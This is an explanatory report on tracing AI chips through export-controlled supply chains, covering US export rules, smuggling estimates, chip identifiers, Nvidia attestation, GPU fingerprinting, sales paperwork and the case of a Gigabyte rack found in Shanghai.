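# Tracing AI Chips and Their Use from Manufacturer to Cloud Customer

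## What is being traced: AI chips, their sellers and the export rules

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the calculations used to train and run AI models. Most are data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs). Nvidia is the largest designer, and AMD and Google design others. The United States restricts where the most powerful chips may go, mainly to keep them out of China. Tracing means finding out whether a chip went where its seller said it would, which may require following it through several owners in several countries. The last owner may also rent the chip to someone who uses it remotely, so locating the chip may not be enough to identify its user.

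### From designer to cloud customer

Most researchers on this subject count AI chips in units of the Nvidia H100. Nvidia designs the H100, and TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer (a "foundry"), fabricates the silicon and packages it with memory. A server builder then mounts the chips, typically eight to a machine, alongside processors, power supplies and network cards from other companies.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes three routes from there to the end customer. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Some buy from a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE. Others buy through distributors, wholesalers that rarely sell to end customers directly and usually work through resellers. There are a handful of large distributors, including Arrow Electronics, Ingram Micro and TD Synnex. The resellers are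 many small firms spread around the world.

The chips end up in a data centre, whose owner may use them, as a university or a bank would, or rent them out, as Amazon and Microsoft do. Companies such as CoreWeave, known as neoclouds, do little besides rent out AI chips. Cloud customers log in and use the chips remotely.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, blamed this "very complicated" chain for smuggling when he testified to the US Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Chips are hard to trace in practice because the records are split among the companies in the chain. Nvidia's sales ledger may name only a server builder, while the data centre is named in the builder's ledger or in that of a reseller in another country.

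### Five questions about one chip

Tracing where a chip went may require answering five questions, each of which depends on a different record.

| Question | Record that answers it |
|---|---|
| Which chip is this? | The serial number on the hardware, or a device key: a secret cryptographic key, unique to the chip, with which it proves its identity |
| Who holds it? | Invoices, shipping papers and transfer notices, which together document the chain of custody; a chip registry would gather them in one database |
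| Where is it? | An inventory that an inspector checks against the racks, or timed messages between the chip and a trusted computer at a known place |
| Who uses it? | The cloud provider's file on its customer: identity, owners, stated purpose |
| For how much computing? | Billing and scheduling logs, and telemetry, the operating data that machines report automatically |

Avellar and Grunewald group their methods into location, end user and end use. End use means whether the customer is computing something the rules forbid, which is harder to establish than the amount of computing. An auditor can see from a bill for 10,000 chip-hours how much the customer computed, but not what it was computing.

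Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and Nvidia customer, appears to have imported more chips than Nvidia found at its sites. Press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put its imports since 2023 at 136,000 or more Nvidia GPUs, based on sales and customs records. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Neither count shows where the other 50,000 or so chips are. They might be in a warehouse, in transit, with another lawful owner, or in China. US investigators suspect diversion, meaning the movement of controlled chips to a place, holder or use that their export terms do not allow. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

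### The export rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It restricted exports of AI chips through *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), saying that China was mobilising resources for military modernisation against US interests. The Commerce Department tightened the controls in October 2023. In April 2025 it added a licence requirement for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China within the earlier limits.

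Every item on the US control list has a classification number. Advanced chips are classified under 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090, so installing the chips in a server does not exempt them from export controls.

Whether a chip belongs in 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed printed on the datasheet. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers, that speed is about 989 trillion operations per second, and 989 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but multiplying by the bit length gives the same TPP, which is why the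 formula includes it. Manufacturers often print a speed twice as high, which assumes that half the entries in a matrix are zeros the chip can skip, but BIS uses the lower figure.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the thresholds. A chip falls in the top class, 3A090.a, if its TPP is 4,800 or more, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls in this class if its performance density, roughly TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more. Designers therefore cannot avoid the class by selling several small, efficient chips in place of a big one. For example, a 300-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 2,000 has a density of 6.7, which puts it in the top class. A second class, 3A090.b, covers data-centre chips with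 mid-range performance.

An exporter sending a controlled chip to a restricted destination needs either a licence, by which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) authorises the transaction, or a licence exception, which is a standing permission with conditions. The requirement also covers reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers between holders within a foreign country. According to the EAR text reproduced by CustomsMobile, licence applicants must attach a purchase order and state the total TPP of the shipment, which would be about 15.8 million for 1,000 H100s. BIS generally limits the licence to the quantity on the order, so the file contains a number that someone could later check against the chips in a rack.

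Some controlled chips can be exported legally with a licence. The US administration has allowed sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory, so an H200 in Shenzhen is evidence of a violation only if no licence covers it. The rules also change quickly. A January 2025 framework extended the licence requirement for top-class chips to the whole world. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* recounts that BIS rescinded the framework and in parallel published guidance on diversion tactics and on warning signs at data centres and cloud providers.

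Much of a seller's liability depends on what it knew. The EAR definition of knowledge, quoted on NYU's compliance and enforcement blog, includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is so, and an enforcer can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts. According to Avellar and Grunewald, once a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, Nvidia and the server builder are liable for what happens next only if they had knowledge that the reseller meant to divert them. But a red flag in the transaction creates a duty to inquire, and an exporter may not "self-blind" by avoiding information. The foreign reseller is also liable, and BIS can fine it unilaterally, though a criminal case requires an indictment and then an extradition.

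A company that receives location data from its chips can no longer claim it didn't know where they were. The rule against self-blinding matters because, without it, a company's safest legal course would be to avoid such data.

### How many chips have gone to China

Nobody has counted the AI chips smuggled into China. The most quoted estimate, 140,000 chips in 2024, comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It is the median of a simulation, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The simulation models two pathways. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and ship them on. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company as a front, buy in bulk from server builders or chip makers, and reexport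 part of the stock. The inputs, such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders, come from press reports where these exist. As a second line of evidence, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock that sellers claimed to have implied around 100,000 H100s, though the researchers call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

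In April 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a newer estimate, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025. In this unit, a faster chip counts as more than one H100 and an older chip as less than one. Epoch AI estimated the flow at both ends, as chips left legitimate sellers and as they reached buyers in China.

One estimate of chip smuggling starts at the selling end, with indictments and press investigations covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowers that total for allegations that may be false or shipments that may have failed, and raises it for undetected smuggling. The resulting median is 530,000. A second estimate starts at the buying end. It multiplies the number of Chinese vendors (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the volume each might handle (204 to 12,000 chips a year), then adds an allowance for buyers who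 use no vendor. Its median is 700,000.

The table shows Epoch AI's comparison of the yearly figures, with 90% ranges in brackets. The middle row is by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, who extended the CNAS estimate into 2025.

| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | Total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | none | 103,000, for 2024 only (13,000–599,000) |
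| Zakaria | CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not fully independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS number, and Epoch AI based its buyer-side estimate largely on CNAS's method. Epoch AI's seller-side estimate is more independent, but nearly nine-tenths of its documented total comes from two cases, Megaspeed and the alleged diversion of servers by people at Super Micro. Courts have yet to test most of the allegations. The detection rate matters even more, and Epoch AI allows it to be anywhere from 10% to 80%. Before any discount for allegations that prove wrong, 282,000 documented H100-equivalents would imply a true total of about 350,000 at an 80% detection rate and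 2.8 million at 10%. The evidence seems reasonably strong that hundreds of thousands of chips were smuggled through 2025, but too weak to support a more exact figure.

Nvidia long played down chip smuggling. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava reported finding 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which the export controls bar from China, inside the network of the state-owned carrier China Telecom. Lava could not say where the chips physically were. Nvidia responded that smuggling is "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

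Export controls exist to limit China's computing power, so the relevant comparison is between the smuggled chips and China's total. Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power located in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a larger Chinese total, 2.8 million H100-equivalents, because it includes chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely. The smuggled chips would still be nearly a quarter of that total. They would be a smaller share of global supply. Nvidia had shipped about 7 million GPUs of its two latest generations by October 2025, according to company figures cited by Epoch AI. The smuggled chips would be 6 or 7% of those, and about 3% of the world's AI computing power once other makers' chips are included.

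Six weeks later Huang told the senators that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) says this was the first time he publicly acknowledged something he had long denied. He did not concede that Nvidia had broken the rules. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to "any customer it believed was diverting or would divert" them. This wording closely follows the knowledge standard, and the statement could be true no matter how many chips reached China.

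How Nvidia interpreted the signs at Megaspeed is therefore central. According to NPR, Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after visiting its data centres. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes Huang as saying that on those visits "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes".

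### Who evades the controls

Evaders of the export rules vary widely in resources and skill, so a check that stops one may not slow another. The least capable are careless resellers, who want the sale and do not ask why a new company with no data centre needs 200 GPUs. They do not forge documents, and a rule requiring them to ask, backed by a fine, may be enough to stop them.

The small smugglers on Epoch AI's list include a college student with six chips and a Shenzhen merchant with 60. Professional brokers deal in larger quantities. According to CNAS, Chinese sellers told reporters that they use several distributors and overseas shell companies, and relabel shipments as tea or toys. One broker, who calls himself William, arranged a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff, but Epoch AI still counts all the chips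 as smuggled. Avellar and Grunewald expect paperwork alone to do little against such brokers, because they rate document checks as useful only against evaders of low to moderate sophistication.

A front company that runs a real cloud business is harder to catch because it has a building, customers and a plausible reason to order thousands of chips. An insider at a server builder is also harder to catch because they know what the inspectors will look at.

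Some users can access AI chips remotely without smuggling them. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman, Senator Tim Scott, naming remote access, smuggling and third-country intermediaries as ways around the controls. He cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Chips used this way can be in the locations listed in their paperwork. Renting them was generally lawful before a November 2026 rule on remote access, and only the cloud provider's records can show who is using them.

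States are the most capable evaders, and it is not always obvious when one is involved. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examines Chinese universities as buyers of restricted chips. One of them has supplied a marine design institute ultimately owned by a state-owned defence shipbuilder, but on an order form it would appear only as a university. A government that took part directly could also keep foreign inspectors out and have a well-equipped laboratory try to break the chip's security.

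## Identify the individual chip

A server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs has at least 26 identifiers that could help trace it. The chassis and the baseboard that the GPUs plug into each have a serial number. Each GPU has a serial number, a separate identifier that only software can read, and a device key. When a technician removes a GPU to repair or rearrange the machine, some of these identifiers stay with the server and others leave with the GPU. Two accurate records of the same server may therefore not match if one lists the chassis and the other lists the GPUs.

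### Serial numbers and software identifiers

The server builder assigns the chassis serial number and prints it on the case, where anyone at the rack can read it. Software may also report it. The manual for nvidia-smi, Nvidia's command-line tool for managing its GPUs, lists fields for the chassis serial number and the GPU's slot in the chassis. These values help a technician find a GPU in a data center, but they do not identify the GPU itself because both change when it moves to another server.

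Nvidia assigns each data-centre GPU a unique serial number. According to Nvidia's *How to Locate the Serial Number of an NVIDIA GPU* (2023), every card has a sticker with the number and a bar code, and an operator can also get the number without opening the server. One nvidia-smi command prints the serial numbers of all the GPUs in a machine. Many servers also have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use to manage the machine remotely, which can often list the GPUs.

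According to the nvidia-smi manual, the serial number is globally unique and unchangeable, but several GPUs on one board may share a board serial number. In the forum thread *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, a user looked through published nvidia-smi output and found that GeForce consumer cards always reported "N/A" for the serial number. Part numbers are easy to confuse with serial numbers, but they identify a product, so an auditor who collected them by mistake would get the same value for thousands of GPUs.

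Software can also read a GPU's UUID (universally unique identifier). The UUID is as permanent as the serial number but is not printed on any label, so an inspector holding a GPU needs a record of which UUID belongs to which serial number. An operator can make this record in seconds, since nvidia-smi reports both, but an operator who controls the server's software can also falsify the output. A record that Nvidia made at the factory would be better evidence.

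Records often become inaccurate because of legitimate repairs. Suppose technicians replace 5% of GPU modules each year, or 400 modules in a fleet of 1,000 eight-GPU servers. The chance that a given server still has all eight of its original GPUs after a year is 0.95^8, or 66%. About a third of the servers would no longer match the GPU serial numbers recorded at delivery, although every chassis label would still be correct. A chip registry would need to record each replacement so that inspectors don't spend their time on false alarms.

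| Identifier | Who assigns it | Who can read it | After a repair or move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chassis serial number | Server builder | Anyone at the rack; management software | Stays with the chassis, even if all the GPUs change |
| Baseboard serial number | Nvidia, on its own baseboards | Anyone who opens the server; management software | Stays with the baseboard |
| GPU serial number | Nvidia | Anyone who can see the card or module; management software | Moves with the module; a replacement has a new number |
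| UUID | Nvidia | Software only | Moves with the GPU |
| Device key | Nvidia, during manufacture | Nobody directly; the chip signs messages with it | Stays in the silicon |

A workshop could also take the GPU off a damaged board and solder it to another. The device key would move with the GPU but the printed serial number would stay on the old board, so a registry that held only serial numbers would lose track of the GPU.

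### How attestation works

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares chip attestation with the way phone networks block stolen phones. A phone transmits its identification number when it joins a network, and the network checks the number against a list of stolen phones. A secret device key provides stronger evidence of identity than a transmitted number because an AI chip can prove that it holds the key without revealing it.

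The secret is the private half of a pair of keys. The chip signs messages with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Calculating the private key from the public one is infeasible: for the 384-bit elliptic-curve keys in the H100, the best known methods on ordinary computers would take around 2^192 steps. Nvidia's technical introduction to the H100's security features and its later documentation set out the procedure:

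1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a private key into fuses on the chip. It keeps the public key and issues a certificate, a signed statement that this public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.
2. A verifier, such as a customer or an auditor, sends the GPU a fresh random number, known as a nonce.
3. The GPU returns a signed report that contains the nonce and measurements of its firmware. The measurements are short digests that change if anyone alters the code.
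4. The verifier checks the signature against the GPU's certificate, and checks that Nvidia issued the certificate.
5. The verifier confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes.
6. The verifier asks Nvidia whether it has revoked the certificate.

The nonce prevents a cheat from recording a valid answer and reusing it later. A verifier can run the checks on its own computer or, as Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* explains, send the evidence to Nvidia's remote attestation service and receive a signed result.

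Step 4 usually involves a chain of certificates. In the chain Nvidia documents for its network switch trays, a root authority certifies an intermediate authority, which certifies an authority at each manufacturing facility, which in turn certifies the devices. If a thief stole one factory's signing key, Nvidia could revoke that factory's authority without affecting the others, but genuine devices from that factory would then fail the check too.

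When a verifier checks whether a certificate has been revoked, the service returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The sample reply in Nvidia's *API Documentation* is valid for 24 hours, so a verifier that stored it could miss a revocation for up to a day. Nvidia can also put a certificate on hold, which makes its software show a warning. A hold might suit a shipment that has gone missing but may turn up. Revoking a certificate does not switch the chip off, so a stolen H100 can still train models for an owner who never requests an attestation from it.

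Nvidia issues the certificates, publishes the reference values and answers the revocation queries in this procedure, which is awkward if the purpose is to check on Nvidia's own sales. There are partial remedies. Intel offers its own attestation service for the H100 and B200 (Intel, 2026). A data-centre industry specification from the Open Compute Project lets another party issue its own certificate for a device's identity once the device has proved that identity with the maker's certificate. An export authority could certify chips this way before they left the country, but it would have to build and secure the infrastructure.

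### Which chips can do it

Nvidia says the H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data from the server's operator and depends on attestation. Before the H100, Nvidia had introduced firmware authentication with the V100, then encrypted firmware and the ability to revoke old versions. The hardware that anchors attestation arrived with Hopper, the H100's generation. The next generation, Blackwell, uses the same attestation process for a single GPU, according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* also covers the newer Rubin chips.

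The most important gap is probably the A100, from the generation before Hopper. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 4,992, just inside the top export-control class. A tracing scheme that relied on device keys would miss it. Nvidia's documents are not fully consistent on this point. *GPU Claims*, which lists the contents of an attestation result, includes a check that the chip is either Ampere (the A100's generation) or Hopper. The same entry omits Blackwell, so it is a poor guide to which chips qualify.

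Even on a newer chip, the operator has to turn the feature on by switching the GPU into confidential-computing mode and resetting it, according to Nvidia's documentation. The server also needs a suitable AMD or Intel processor. The mode slows the GPU a little. In tests reported in Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, a server of B300 GPUs running one large language model lost 1% to 7.5% of its throughput, depending on the workload. Nvidia designed attestation as a check at start-up, before a customer hands over any secrets, but a tracing scheme would need to repeat it for as long as the chip was in service.

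AMD has a similar system for its server processors, the general-purpose chips that sit beside the accelerators. According to the IETF wiki page *AMD Key Distribution Service*, AMD publishes a certificate for each physical processor, which a verifier can trace back to AMD's root certificate. AMD does not appear to have published an equally detailed procedure for outsiders to challenge its Instinct AI chips, nor does Google for its TPUs. Google has kept most TPUs in its own data centres, where it can identify them from its inventory, but that does not help an outside auditor check the inventory.

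### What a valid answer proves

A valid answer proves that something holding this chip's private key signed a report after the verifier chose the nonce. If the key has never left the chip, the answer also shows that the chip has power, can communicate and is running firmware that Nvidia recognises.

Attestation does not show where the chip is. *GPU Claims* lists about 30 items for each GPU, including the driver version, certificate status and whether debugging is enabled, but not its location or owner. An H100 in Shenzhen would produce the same valid response as one in Singapore. A verifier has to time the response to learn anything about the chip's distance.

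The verifier also cannot be certain that the key is still inside the chip. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists the attacks that Nvidia designed confidential computing to resist. These include software attacks and "basic physical attacks", such as tapping the connection between the GPU and the processor, but not "sophisticated physical attacks", which the paper puts out of scope. This limit is reasonable for a cloud customer worried about a nosy operator, since few operators would take a GPU to a laboratory to read one customer's data. But a smuggler or a hostile government may own the chip and have years to work on it. A well-equipped laboratory might extract the key and use it to answer the verifier on behalf of a chip that had gone elsewhere.

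How much this matters depends on the cost of extracting a key, for which there seems to be no public figure. Each chip has its own key, so one extraction lets an attacker impersonate only one chip. To hide the diversion of 1,000 chips, the attacker would have to extract 1,000 keys and might destroy some chips in the process. That would deter most of the brokers and front companies seen in smuggling cases so far. It might not deter a state, particularly if its engineers found a design flaw that made every later extraction cheap.

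### Fingerprints instead of keys

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying a GPU by its physical quirks, so that there is no stored secret for a laboratory to extract. No two chips come out of the factory exactly alike, and tiny differences affect how fast their parts run. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) used these differences to show that a website could distinguish devices with identical graphics hardware by timing small drawing tasks. The experiment covered 2,550 devices, according to BleepingComputer's *Researchers use GPU fingerprinting to track users online*.

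Tee and Happel's method sets up a race. A GPU contains many processing units that work in parallel; an H200 has 132. The program picks one thread, or stream of instructions, in each unit, makes it wait for a short random delay, and then has it read a shared counter and add one. The number that a thread reads shows when it arrived relative to the others. The program repeats the race over many rounds, and the full list of numbers is the fingerprint. To compare two fingerprints *a* and *b*, the verifier adds up the differences between their entries:

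distance = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|

A small distance between two fingerprints suggests that they came from the same GPU. A cheater could record a single fixed fingerprint and replay it, so the program starts from a number called a seed, which determines the threads and the delays. Each seed produces a different fingerprint. Before sale, the manufacturer would run every GPU on many seeds and store the results. Later, the verifier would send a seed that it had never used with that GPU and compare the resulting fingerprint with the stored one.

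Tee and Happel tested 24 rented H200s, running each ten times on each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. They treated eight of the ten runs as the stored record and tried to identify the GPU from the other two. They picked the right GPU 98.8% of the time using one run, and every time when they took the better match of two runs. All the GPUs were the same model, so the method must have picked up differences between individual chips.

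Twenty-four GPUs is a small sample, though. The 95% confidence interval on the perfect score goes down to 98.5%, and at that accuracy each round of checks on 100,000 GPUs would produce 1,500 mistakes. Two GPUs are also more likely to look alike in a larger group. But a verifier normally knows which GPU it expects to hear from, and checking an answer against one record is easier than finding its match among 100,000.

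The test also did not cover what happens as a chip ages, heats up, loses power or travels by truck. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) provides a little evidence on stability. Alpay and Alpay measured how long each part of an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, takes to reach different regions of memory, every minute for six hours at full load. The pattern hardly changed, and its correlation with the first measurement stayed above 0.9997. But this was one card at a fairly steady temperature, and six hours is a tiny part of a working life of several years. They also told two GPUs apart with 100% accuracy, but these were different models with different numbers of processing units. They acknowledge that this does not show that the method can separate two GPUs of the same model. Their technique looks more useful for catching a cloud provider that bills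 for one model and supplies another.

Registration could take hours per GPU. A verifier that checks each GPU once a day for five years and never reuses a seed needs 1,825 seeds. At 2.9 seconds a run and eight stored runs per seed, as in Tee and Happel's test, registering each GPU would take almost 12 hours before the manufacturer could ship it. Weekly checks would cut this to about 1.7 hours. GPUs already in the field would be harder to register, because someone would first have to confirm that the GPU being registered was the right one.

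The length of a run also makes it harder for a verifier to use the response time to estimate how far away the chip is. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. A variation of only 1% in the run time, or 29 milliseconds, would be enough to hide a move of 2,900 kilometres, since the signal has to travel both ways. Tee and Happel accept that the program must run at a consistent speed, and that the scheme fails if an adversary can run it faster or simulate the chip. They suggest several rounds of attempted attacks before anyone relies on it. Fingerprinting is promising but still experimental, whereas Nvidia already ships attestation.

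### Comparing the methods

| Method | Cost | Resistance to forgery | Must the chip have power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed label | Almost nothing to print; an inspector's time to read | Low: anyone can print a copy | No |
| Number reported by software | Almost nothing | Low if the operator is dishonest | Yes |
| Device key | Already in Hopper and later chips; set-up work, and up to 7.5% of throughput in Nvidia's tests | High against software attacks; uncertain against a good laboratory | Yes |
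| Fingerprint | Perhaps hours of registration per GPU, then seconds per check | Unknown | Yes |

Labels are the easiest identifiers to forge, as the dummy servers with false serial-number stickers in the Super Micro case showed. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to look for signs of tampering. But a label is the only identifier that works on a GPU in a sealed box. Chips spend weeks in factories, warehouses and aircraft before anyone turns them on, and may spend months in storage if the buyer's data centre is late. During that time no one can challenge a device key or run a fingerprinting program.

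If Nvidia gave inspectors its factory record matching serial numbers to public keys, they could scan the labels on a whole shipment, pick a few GPUs at random, install them in a working server and challenge them. If 10% of the GPUs in a large shipment were fakes with copied labels, a random sample of 22 would include at least one about 90% of the time.

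## Record every sale and transfer

A serial number helps trace a chip only if someone recorded it each time the chip changed hands. Exporters of AI chips already produce a lot of paperwork, but most of it describes shipments by model and quantity. An auditor can often use it to confirm that 1,000 H100s left for Malaysia, but not to identify the individual chips.

### The papers behind a shipment

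The buyer sends a purchase order and usually signs an end-user statement, which gives the user's name, the location and the purpose. The exporter gets a licence or records which licence exception it is using. If the goods are leaving the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder files Electronic Export Information, a declaration to the government's Automated Export System. The carrier issues an air waybill, or a bill of lading for sea freight, and the receiving warehouse writes a receipt.

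| Paper | What it records | Chip serial numbers? | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Parties, classification, quantity, total TPP | Not normally | BIS and the licence holder |
| Purchase order | Model, quantity, price | No | Buyer and seller |
| End-user statement | User, location, purpose | Not normally | Exporter |
| Invoice and packing list | Goods, price, parties | Sometimes, on the packing list | Buyer and seller |
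| Electronic Export Information | Parties, classification, quantity, value, destination | No | Exporter and US government |
| Air waybill or bill of lading | Packages, weight, route | No | Carrier, shipper and recipient |
| Warehouse receipt | What arrived and when | Often, if staff scan the labels | Warehouse and recipient |

An export declaration could list the chips' serial numbers, but a purchase order cannot, because the factory may not have made the chips yet. The declaration already has a field for a used vehicle's identification number, so a used car leaving the United States is easier to trace individually than a server worth ten times as much.

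The EAR require companies to keep transaction records for five years. The period restarts if a company learns of a later reexport or diversion, but for a seller that never hears about a resale, it runs from the seller's own sale. An AI chip can still be useful after five years, when the records of its first sale may be gone.

Many AI servers also never pass through the United States. A Taiwanese company may build a server and ship it straight to Malaysia. US export rules still cover that shipment, but nobody files Electronic Export Information for it, so US officials have to get the details from the builder or from Taiwan.

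### Auditing a sample of chips

Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors trace a random sample of chips through the whole set of documents, from manufacturer to final facility. In outline, an audit would go like this:

1. The auditor draws serial numbers at random from the seller's ledger. Drawing them from the data centre's inventory would miss any chip that never arrived.
2. The auditor compares the licence or exception, export declaration, purchase order, invoice and end-user statement. The parties, quantities and destinations should agree.
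3. The auditor checks that the goods moved as declared, using the carrier's tracking data, the waybill and the warehouse receipts.
4. The auditor looks for each serial number in the final facility's intake log. This usually requires the server builder's assembly record, which shows which GPUs went into which chassis.
5. The auditor asks the company to explain any mismatch. A repair record may account for it.

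An auditor can find diverted GPUs more reliably by sampling from every customer's lot than by sampling at random from all sales. Suppose a server builder sells 1,000 GPUs to 50 customers, 20 each, and one customer diverts its whole lot. A random sample of 60 GPUs has about a 70% chance of including a diverted one (1 − 0.98^60). A sample of one GPU from each customer's lot is certain to include one, and it requires checking only 50 GPUs. If checking each GPU's sales records took three hours, the audit would take 150 hours, or about a month of one person's time.

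However, the records can include a diverted chip without anyone noticing the diversion, because a customer can forge an intake log. BIS already has the authority to review these documents, though it is unclear how systematically it does so. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of the reading, on an online platform that BIS would have to build. Outside auditors would need special access, because the government keeps export declarations confidential.

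A US auditor can usually trace a chip only as far as a foreign reseller, because the next invoice is in the reseller's books and the auditor has no general power to open them. Nvidia or a server builder could write audit rights into its sales contract, but these would bind only the reseller, not whoever bought the chips from it. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that tracing every chip through the reseller network is not feasible. They would limit these audits to direct sales by US companies and their overseas subsidiaries, which leaves out the route that most small smugglers use.

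### What Malaysia and Singapore require

Resellers' own governments could fill some of this gap. In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that exporting, transhipping or transiting high-performance US AI chips would require a permit and 30 days' notice to the authorities. The permit creates a record when chips cross the border, but not when a Malaysian reseller sells them to another Malaysian company.

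Singapore requires permits for goods on its strategic goods list, and traders must keep the supporting documents for five years. It builds the list from multilateral agreements, which do not include the US category 3A090, so a chip that needs a US licence does not automatically need a Singaporean permit. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, alleging that they misled the suppliers about where the servers would go. Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong has since said that Singapore is reviewing how to strengthen its rules on illegal trade, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

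US law now covers some of these resales too. Since 19 November 2026, advanced chips going to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil have needed a US licence, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Buyers with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt, as long as the seller reports the transaction. A sale between two Malaysian companies can therefore require a US licence, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still has to find out that it happened. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls, which may give their governments a reason to open resellers' records to inspection.

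### The Gigabyte rack in Shanghai

In November 2026 journalists traced a server rack from China back to its first buyer, starting from a loan filing that included the rack's serial number. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged the rack, an Nvidia GB300 NVL72, as collateral for 96 million yuan ($14 million). The rack contains 72 Blackwell Ultra chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Jensen Huang had once claimed that such racks were too big to smuggle, according to The Business Times.

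*Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's reporters then entered the serial number in a public warranty database, which identified the Taiwanese company Gigabyte as the builder. Gigabyte declined to tell them who had bought it. But three days later, a Gigabyte spokesperson said the company had matched the serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (AsiaOne, 2026). However, *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Gigabyte was still investigating whether the two racks were the same.

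If the match is right, a loan filing, a warranty database and a builder's ledger were enough to connect the rack in Shanghai with its first sale. None of these records covers the year or so in between. Gigabyte said it did not know how the rack had reached China, and it did not name the customer. It had required written assurances against diversion, and it believed it had since sent the same customer further small shipments. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) points out that a seller cannot learn from a signed pledge where a rack goes afterwards, and that serial numbers often help only after a rack has been diverted.

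EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) adds that the shipment had an export licence, which AsiaOne's account does not mention. Even if the shipment had a licence, it would only show where the rack was supposed to go.

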